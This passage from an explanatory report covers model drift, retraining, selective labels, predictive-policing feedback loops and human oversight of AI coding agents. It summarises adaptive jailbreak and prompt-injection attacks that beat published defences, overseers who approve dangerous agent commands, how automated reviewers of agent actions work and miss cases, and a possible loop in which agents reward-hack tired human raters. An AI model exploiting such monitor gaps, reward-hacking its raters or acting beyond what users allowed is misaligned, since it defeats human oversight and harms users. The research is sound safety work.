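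Opponents did not cause all of this decay. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, especially in how their functions call one another. Android changes, and honest developers adopt new tools. The study doesn't separate the effects of adversarial adaptation from those of ordinary drift.

A detector that relies less on old examples may last longer. *Moirae* (2026) compares trained detectors with a group of AI agents that run each app and examine what it does, without training on labelled malware. Between 2017 and 2021, one trained detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The general models behind such agents probably learned from text written after 2021, so the test does not strictly limit them to information available at the time. The agents' recall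 also fell to about 77% in 2021, because some malware does nothing harmful while the agents are running it. Malware authors can use this tactic to evade even a detector that does not depend on outdated examples.

### A network defender that retrains after every attack

In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) isolated the effect of opponents by simulating both the attackers and the defender. Their detector labeled packets, the small units of data sent over a network, as malicious or benign. Four attacking programs took turns. Each learned to alter malicious packets so that the detector would label them benign, and received an extra reward for using a different method from the others. After each attack, a defending program chose one of four ways to update the detector.

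| Attacker | Accuracy before the attack | Just after the attack | On ordinary and altered packets together | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 89% | 84% | 98% |
| Second | 96% | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| Third | 100% | 7% | 56% | 88% |
| Fourth | 94% | 4% | 45% | 92% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy each time but gave little protection against the next attacker. Rivas and Piplai conclude that the defender had mainly learned the alterations it had already encountered. A bank that tested its screen only after each update would see scores of around 90% and miss the collapses between updates.

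The simulation probably exaggerates how easily real attackers could do this. It used network traffic recorded in 2017, and the attackers changed the numbers that describe a packet rather than the packet itself. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such changes often produce data that no working program could send. When Rivas and Piplai allowed only very small changes, the second attacker hardly reduced accuracy, but the fourth still cut it to 8%.

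### Defences that pass fixed tests

Language models face two common attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Developers often test defences on a fixed set of past attacks, so the tests leave out attackers who adapt to the defence.

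In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) let attackers observe the result of each attempt and revise their injections. Defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the revised ones. These figures come from a small language model and may differ for the strongest current agents. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes such failures to the fact that attackers learn from every attempt, while a fixed defence retains nothing from the attacks it has faced. Newly trained attackers similarly overcame each repair made by KataGo's developers.

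Some defences do withstand attackers who adapt. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests a system designed to prevent untrusted text from authorising an action, however the language model interprets that text. None of the adaptive attackers got an action authorised, even with full knowledge of the system. The test covered only 30 scenarios, but the researchers also checked the guarantee in every possible case of their formal model. The guarantee limits what an agent can do after an attack has misled it, but it does not make the model's judgement reliable, so it helps less with a system that screens payments, where judging is the whole task.

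### How common such attacks are

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need models that resist adversarial attack. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one that is less accurate by *z*. A share *p* of all cases are attacks, which always fool the ordinary model but fool the robust one no more often than other cases do. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

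*z* < *pA*

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. If only one case in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model can be at most about 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. These figures leave out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power for a robust model.

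Raff and colleagues examined eight published cases of supposedly real attacks and found that ordinary security measures could have dealt with most of them. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers recommend registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, which would remove the need to trust the face recognition. Attackers also often have an easier route than fooling a model. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to mislead a diagnostic model could probably just alter the patient's record. Attackers who lack full knowledge of a model also do much worse. In one evaluation the paper cites, they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

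This is a good argument against adopting a robust model by default, but it depends heavily on what errors cost. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the same calculation with *p* at 1% justifies the robust model as long as it loses no more than 8.7 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. Their formula also takes *p* as given, but opponents attack more often once they find that it pays, so a bank that sees few attacks this month can't assume that the number will stay low.

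Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues focus mainly on attacks that use machine learning and left out cases that relied only on human effort. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. Sophisticated attacks may therefore be rare in business while simple evasion is common, and a model can fail against either.

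The need for a robust model depends on how much opponents gain from an error, how easily they can test the system, and whether a measure outside the model, such as an identity check, would stop them. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because the rewards for attacking them are high. They also say robustness should be a long-term goal for other companies, since attackers may turn to the model once other routes are closed. In the meantime, an operator can estimate *p* by having people check a random sample of decisions.

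The payment screen is one of the exceptions, because thieves profit directly from its errors and can keep testing it with small purchases. A hospital's sepsis alert is at the other extreme, because hardly anyone gains when it misses a patient. Ordinary drift is a greater risk to the hospital, and a model hardened against attacks could do more harm than the attacks it prevented if it was less accurate on real patients.

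## Retraining and its side effects

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on newer data, then test and deploy the new version. Besides the computing expense, staff have to check the new version and users have to adjust to it.

Suppose each update costs *K*, and every day without one adds *s* to the daily losses from stale predictions. Updating every *T* days then costs, on average per day,

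*K*/*T* + *sT*/2

The cheapest interval is √(2*K*/*s*). With *K* = €8,000 and *s* = €10, it is 40 days and costs €400 a day. Updating twice as often or half as often would cost €500 a day. The formula assumes steady decay, but some of the models Vela and colleagues followed worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, and no fixed interval suits such a model. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) criticises calendar schedules for updating too early in quiet periods and too late after a change.

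The alternative is to retrain when something indicates a change. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes to retrain when

*P*(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

The churn cost is the cost of an unnecessary update, and the bias cost is the loss from leaving a model in place after conditions have changed. If these are €8,000 and €40,000, the bank should retrain once it thinks a change is more than 20% likely. That probability is hard to estimate because a bad week may be noise. The bank can start from a higher estimate around known events, such as a new law or a price change.

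A third option is continuous learning, in which every newly labelled case changes the model slightly. Amazon's FraudFox adjusts its weights in this way.

### Schedules, triggers and continuous learning compared

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiment, a simple linear model classified 10,000 cases in order, and the link between features and outcome changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One spaced its updates evenly, one retrained when the recent error rate passed 27%, and one retrained when a statistical test detected a change in the errors. The table gives accuracy after the halfway change for a model that stayed fixed between updates.

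| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Two alternating patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining did best on sudden and gradual change because the triggers used their updates badly. The error threshold reacted to noise, and 66% to 77% of its updates came before anything had changed. The statistical test often missed gradual change entirely. The error threshold did best on alternating patterns, but not by a statistically significant margin.

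Continuous learning made the choice of retraining policy almost irrelevant. A model that learned from every case averaged about 77% with or without full retraining. Dasari therefore advises firms to invest in continuous updates before better triggers.

That advice depends on labels arriving immediately, as they did in the simulation, but a bank may not learn of a theft for weeks. The simulation also strictly limited the number of updates, so a false alarm did more harm than it would at a firm that could pay for an extra update. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested a learned retraining policy with delayed labels and found that it beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. The case against triggers is therefore strongest for simple ones.

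In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared retraining with recalibration on 1.35 million loans. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 unit to each recalibration, which corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of borrowers.

| Policy, 2010 to 2018 | Average AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
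| No updates | 0.608 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 9 |
| Updates triggered by drift and poor results | 0.641 | 12 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 45 |

The triggered policy retrained once in nine years and achieved about 60% of the improvement for 27% of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds by comparing variants on the same nine years, so a lender that had to choose them in advance might do worse. They also trained on the previous year's loans as if every loan's outcome were already known, which favours yearly retraining because many borrowers default later.

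### Selective labels

Those records cover only loans that a lender granted. A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if she releases him. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when the decision itself determines whether they can be observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial audits.

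Suppose 1,000 employees and self-employed people apply for loans, and 90% of each group would repay. The model learned about the self-employed from a few records made during a recession, so it predicts that only 60% of them will repay. The lender requires a predicted repayment rate of at least 80%.

| | Applicants | Predicted to repay | Would repay | Loans granted | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
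| Employees | 800 | 90% | 90% | 800 | 720 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 60% | 90% | 0 | unknown |

Of the 800 borrowers the lender accepted, 720 repaid, which matches the predicted 90%. The lender can't check its predictions for the people it refused, 180 of whom would have repaid. The new records contain no self-employed borrowers, so retraining on them can't correct the estimate for that group. If the model instead predicted 90% for a group in which only 60% repay, the lender would grant the loans and see the defaults, and retraining would correct the error. Retraining on accepted cases therefore tends to correct overestimates of a group's repayment rate but leave underestimates in place.

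*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the stable model that full information would produce, even if the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour. The condition under which repeated retraining converges does not apply here, because it assumes that the developer sees every outcome.

Lenders often use "reject inference", which assigns estimated outcomes to the applicants they refused. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) develops one such method, because models trained only on accepted borrowers do worse when lenders apply them to all applicants. The estimates still need a basis, because if the lender in the example used its model's own predictions, they would just confirm the 60%.

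Granting some loans at random gives better evidence. If the lender accepted 20 of the 200 self-employed applicants, about 18 would repay instead of the predicted 12. If the true repayment rate were 60%, as the model predicted, 18 or more would repay in fewer than one in 200 such trials, and about eight would typically default. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that one lending platform, which normally approved 37% of first applications, approved every application without screening for three weeks. A court could hardly test a model this way, because it would have to release defendants at random.

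### Feedback loops

Selective labels leave gaps in the records. A system that also decides where people look can fill the records with evidence for its own predictions. Police departments in several American cities have used software that predicts where crime will occur from records of past incidents. Officers who go to the predicted areas find crime there and record it, and the next version of the software learns from those records.

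*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area that a single officer covers. Each day a ball is drawn at random and returned to the urn, and the officer visits the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour is added, which makes future visits to the area more likely.

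Suppose a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 47.6% of their time in A, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols. They model the allocation as an urn of balls labelled A or B. A ball drawn at random decides which area is visited next, and finding crime there adds another ball for that area. If the urn is evenly split, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of belonging to B. Once B has 60% of the balls, the chance is 62.3%. This chance always exceeds B's current share, so that share tends to keep growing.

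This result takes a very long time to appear. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and chance plays no part, B needs about 31 billion recorded crimes to reach 90% of the balls. Luck in the first few days matters far more. With the same start and equal crime rates, each area's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of them.

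Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because residents can report them wherever the officer happens to be. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives these long-run shares for the same two areas:

| Weight given to crimes that officers discover | Share of patrols in area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

An even mixture barely distorts the patrols, so the loop is most dangerous for offences that residents rarely report, such as drug use. The calculation assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime, which may not be true.

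Ensign and colleagues also describe Lum and Isaac's earlier simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, using drug crime data from Oakland, California. The program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged widely from the drug use that public health data suggested. PredPol sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions, so a small lead in predicted crime affects where officers go more than it does in the urn model.

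The police can weaken the feedback loop by adjusting for how often officers visited each area. Eleven crimes in 100 visits and one crime in 10 visits are similar rates, although the first area has eleven times as many records. This correction works only while officers keep visiting both areas.

### Forgetting

Retraining can also remove knowledge that a model will need again. Developers often train on a moving window of recent data so that outdated patterns don't interfere, but a short window can leave out a season that last year's version handled well. Neural networks can lose older patterns even without such a window, because training on new cases changes the weights that store them.

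Dasari's loan data weakly suggest that retraining can cause forgetting. A continuously updated model was right 71.5% of the time without scheduled full retraining and 70.2% with it. Dasari attributes the loss to full retraining on a small recent sample, which briefly discarded what the model had learned. The 1.3-point gap is below the study's two-point threshold for practical significance, and the experiment was not designed to measure forgetting.

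A bank that expects conditions to return can keep older data in the training set, or store an old version of the model and restore it later. Keeping older data slows the model's adaptation to new fraud, because with a twelve-month window, a method that appeared a month ago can appear in only about a twelfth of the records. A stored version helps only if the bank recognises when the old conditions have returned. With either approach, the bank can test every new version on a saved set of December payments before releasing it.

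### Test results go out of date

An update replaces the model used in earlier tests. The payment screen in the first example made 1,095 errors a day. A new version with the same score could make its errors on entirely different payments, and the two versions would then give different decisions for 2,190 customers a day. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal test scores can also differ under unusual conditions, so if the old version did well in a trial under such conditions, the bank can't assume the new one will too.

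Rahman and Tabassum note that a sharp shift in credit scores can also force a bank to seek new approval for its cut-offs from risk committees and regulators. Continuous learning makes approval harder, since the model may change before testing is finished. The model can also learn from wrong or poisoned labels before anyone has checked them. These are reasons to be cautious about Dasari's advice where errors have serious consequences.

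### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices face this problem because they approve a device on evidence about a particular version. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise planned changes in advance.

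Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes; the method for developing, validating and releasing them; and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

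Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer should state in advance what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or observed drift. It should also keep test data separate from training data and set the criteria that a new version must meet. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the change.

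The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the previous one and the original device. If a plan allowed recall to fall by up to one percentage point, five successive updates could each lose a point and pass the comparison with the previous version, while recall fell from 90% to 85%. The second update would fail the comparison with the original because its recall would be two points lower.

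The plans are meant for a limited number of specific changes within the device's intended use. The 2024 edition also allows automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. Other countries may follow a similar model. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, adopts the same three parts but warns that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans. The rules for devices based on generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to assess these devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

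A plan does not remove the problem of selective labels. If hospitals confirm a disease only in patients the device flagged, new test data will contain few of the cases it missed, and a new version that misses just as many could pass the test.

### When retraining repairs a model

Label shift and faulty data feeds have simpler remedies than retraining, and some drift does no measurable harm. Dasari examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted and found no consistent loss of performance.

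Retraining can help when the link between payments and fraud has changed, provided that the new records reflect the change and most are labeled correctly. In the earlier example of concept drift, the screen caught 20 of the 200 daily deceptions in which customers sent the money themselves. Suppose victims report half of the other 180 within a month and never report the rest. The bank then labels 110 of the 200 correctly and records the other 90 as honest payments. A retrained model can learn the new pattern but will underestimate the risk, giving a score of about 11% to a payment whose true risk is 20%. The bank can correct for this if it can estimate how many victims never report the fraud.

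The deception also has to remain in use for longer than the bank needs to collect labels and release the new version. The recorded features have to distinguish payments made under deception from honest ones. If the amounts, devices and recipients look the same in both, more training data won't separate them, and the bank would have to record something new, such as whether the customer was on a phone call while she made the payment.

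## Why human overseers intervene less over time

Retraining depends partly on labels from people who check a system's decisions, such as the investigators who examine a bank's payment alerts. But people who watch a system that rarely fails tend to check less of its work over time. They then miss individual errors, and the bank loses some of the evidence that would reveal drift.

### Four ways to miss an error

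Suppose a bank uses a software agent to settle payment disputes, and an analyst has to approve each refund it proposes. After the agent has gone months without a mistake, she opens fewer customer records before approving. This is automation complacency, in which the person assigned to watch an automated system checks it less. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. The analyst shows it if she opens a record, sees that the shop has already repaid the customer, and approves the refund anyway because the agent proposed it.

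People also miss errors because their attention tends to fall during long periods of monitoring. The analyst would probably miss more wrong refunds in her last hour than in her first, even if a colleague rather than a machine had proposed them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on attention, distinguishes this loss of vigilance from complacency towards a reliable system.

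Rare errors are harder to spot, even for someone who is fresh and looks at every case. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of the targets in a visual search when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people for *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses to wandering attention, so this problem may overlap with the loss of vigilance.

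The bank could tell the four apart by making different comparisons.

| Cause of missed errors | What the bank could compare |
|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Share of records the analyst opens now and when the agent was new |
| Automation bias | Her decisions on similar cases with and without the agent's recommendation |
| Loss of vigilance | Errors she misses early and late in a shift |
| Rarity of errors | Errors she misses in test batches with many wrong refunds and with few |

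Less checking is not always a fault. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions of complacency generally require that checking fall below a suitable rate and that the shortfall cause failures. Judging whether the analyst is complacent therefore requires an estimate of how much checking is worthwhile.

### When less checking makes sense

Take a programmer who supervises a coding agent and can inspect each command before it runs. A check is worth its cost only if

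*pqL* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the command is harmful, *q* the chance that she notices this if she checks, *L* the loss if a harmful command runs, and *c* the cost of the check. With *q* = 0.8, *L* = $2,000 and *c* = $1, a check saves $1.60 on average when one command in 1,000 is harmful, so checking pays. When one in 5,000 is harmful, a check saves only $0.32, and she does better to let the commands run. The two sides are equal at one in 1,600.

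By this reasoning, someone who checks less as a system improves is using her time well. The argument assumes that she knows *p*, that *q* stays constant, that every command puts the same amount at risk, and that she bears the loss herself.

She can learn *p* only from past commands. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 1,600, she would have to check about 6,000 commands without finding a harmful one, which takes 30 working days at 200 commands a day. Suppose she does this and stops checking, and then the supplier updates the model, which raises the true rate from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000. Checking would now save her $120 a day after its cost, but she is no longer collecting the data that would show this. Damage would occur about once a week instead of once every five weeks, and the first incident would look like bad luck. Checking ten random commands a day would hardly help, because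 she would need about 125 working days on average to find one harmful command.

A human overseer's chance of noticing an error, *q*, can also fall, either because she is tired or because errors have become rare. If *q* drops to 0.136, a check at the higher error rate saves only 27 cents. Careless checks take less time, which may be why people keep making them.

The potential loss varies as well. If a command could destroy data worth $200,000, checking it is worthwhile even when only one such command in 160,000 is harmful. A programmer who has stopped reading routine commands should still read those that delete data.

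The overseer often bears little of the loss from a harmful command. If 1% of the loss falls on her and the rest on her employer or the public, she gains from a check only when more than one command in 16 is harmful. Checking less can then be rational for her and bad for everyone else.

### Flight simulators and a fatal crash

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a program checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

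In one experiment, people monitored a program for failures while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, those whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching failures than those whose program had changing reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the program's reliability changed. This suggests that participants with several tasks were still capable of monitoring but had shifted their attention to the other tasks. Because the experiment compared constant with changing reliability, it doesn't by itself establish that a more reliable system makes people less careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites later research that found complacency more likely with highly reliable systems.

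The shift of attention was not fully rational by one standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often people should ideally check a program that handled one of several tasks in a flight simulation. The ideal rate there did not depend on the program's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of that rate, although their checking became more efficient over time.

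The best-known accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over.

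The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The agency described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A gradual loss of vigilance is a poor explanation for it, because she streamed the show for the whole trip.

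Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so an operator had reason to expect another uneventful trip. The company had also made inattention easier. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one, who also had to record events on a tablet, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operator. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing factors.

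After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, so the person in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A new camera system alerted the crew and a supervisor when that person looked away for several seconds. Making monitoring one person's only task is consistent with the simulator results, although the simulator sessions were much shorter than a working shift.

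### Approving an agent's commands

Software agents have made this kind of oversight an everyday task. The programming agent Claude Code used to ask for approval of each command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment, published in August, comparing manual approval with an automated check.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

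| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so human approval of this kind added almost nothing to the check. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

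Even early in a session, testers approved five in six dangerous commands, so most of the failure was there from the start. Some may have approved commands out of habit, and some may not have recognised the danger. Growing complacency could explain only the later fall in the rejection rate, from 17% to 5%.

The sample was large enough to put the rate for similar people in similar conditions within about 2 percentage points of 13.6%, but the rate may not hold elsewhere. The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each saw only one obvious dangerous command, so the results are weaker evidence about subtle mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the position of that command. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and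 part of the decline would reflect that difference in who was tested. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the product is better than constant approval but wants more independent confirmation of its safety.

Data from real use are consistent with habitual approval. Users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The 97% alone is weak evidence of habit, since attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users of the same product apply much more scrutiny when a request involves their own goals. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans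 they catch.

Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run almost any program without approval.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because another model graded the harm.

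### Whether experienced users still pay attention

A February 2026 study by Anthropic seems to show that users intervene more as they gain experience. Experienced users interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for less experienced users, even though they relied more on automatic approval. Anthropic interpreted this as active monitoring, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

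Interruptions could have risen even if no one became more attentive. Suppose users interrupt only in sessions with automatic approval, and do so in 25% of turns. If those sessions grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 10%. The assumption is extreme, but it shows that a shift toward automatic approval could produce the whole increase. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

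Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because people can be good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood them and still approve a dangerous command. The February study shows that experienced users still steer their agents. The August experiment is much better evidence on whether people catch dangerous actions, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

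Sometimes people intervene less because there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Under the checking calculation, intervening less is the right response to such improvement, as long as the remaining errors are not the most harmful ones.

### Automated review

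One remedy is to have another program handle routine approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of this automated check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A language model checks the rest in two stages. The first is a fast filter that blocks when in doubt, and it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons at greater length about whatever the filter stopped, which cuts that share to 0.4%.

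The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the reviewer to approve something, which avoids one route to automation bias.

The longer second stage also lets some harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

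Automated review can also make the remaining human work easier. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reviewed actions are harmful, and the check performs as it did in these early tests. It would block 83 of them, along with about 400 harmless actions. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would find a harmful one about every sixth time instead of once in 1,000, so rarity would be much less of a problem. But nobody would see the 17 harmful actions that the check missed.

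Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The automated check on the system's actions is also a model, so it can be brittle or go out of date, and Anthropic hired outside testers to attack it. After repeated blocks, the check returns the decision to the user, who may by then be out of practice.

### Redesigning the work for human judgement

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for changing the overseer's job. They start from the premise that nobody can test an agent in advance for everything it might do, so people have to supervise it while it runs. Supervision takes attention, an understanding of the situation and knowledge of the task. Long use of automation weakens all three, partly through loss of skill. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that most current products make this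 worse because they require constant approvals and give the overseer too much detail.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries and simple plans that a tired person will accept. People then look less closely, and their approvals become a worse training signal. This would be reward hacking that exploits the human rater. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not measure it.

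Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to how overseers work. An overseer could record her own decision before she sees the agent's, which guards against automation bias. The agent could submit its work for review in complete logical units. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. They could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, or track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it, since an analyst whose employer measures her review time can leave the window open for longer.

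Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a plan she must keep in mind. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about supervising an agent. The decline in Anthropic's experiment is more relevant, though it occurred within single sessions, so it can't show whether people adapt over months.

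Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but they point out that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. Similarly, some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so they may review the plan carefully but leave the agent's actions unchecked.

The evidence for the proposed changes comes mostly from other kinds of work. Planting errors, for example, makes errors less rare and lets the employer measure the overseer's *q* directly. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among the scans did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieves. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for measuring attention than for restoring it. They also can't be used to measure *p*, because the employer decides how many to plant.

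Anthropic's experiment compared automated review with ordinary permission prompts, not with a redesigned process, so it does not show which remedy is better. The two can also be combined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action in long tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, together with monitoring and AI-assisted review. This matches the checking calculation, in which a larger potential loss justifies a check even when errors are rare. It also suggests relaxing approval once an agent has proved reliable but, as described earlier, a good record can come from conditions that no longer hold.

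### Whether AI reviewers also grow lax

Unlike human checking, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment did not get worse as sessions got longer. But AI agents can still neglect checking when they share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a programming task among eight others. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

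In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, at most half the cases, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

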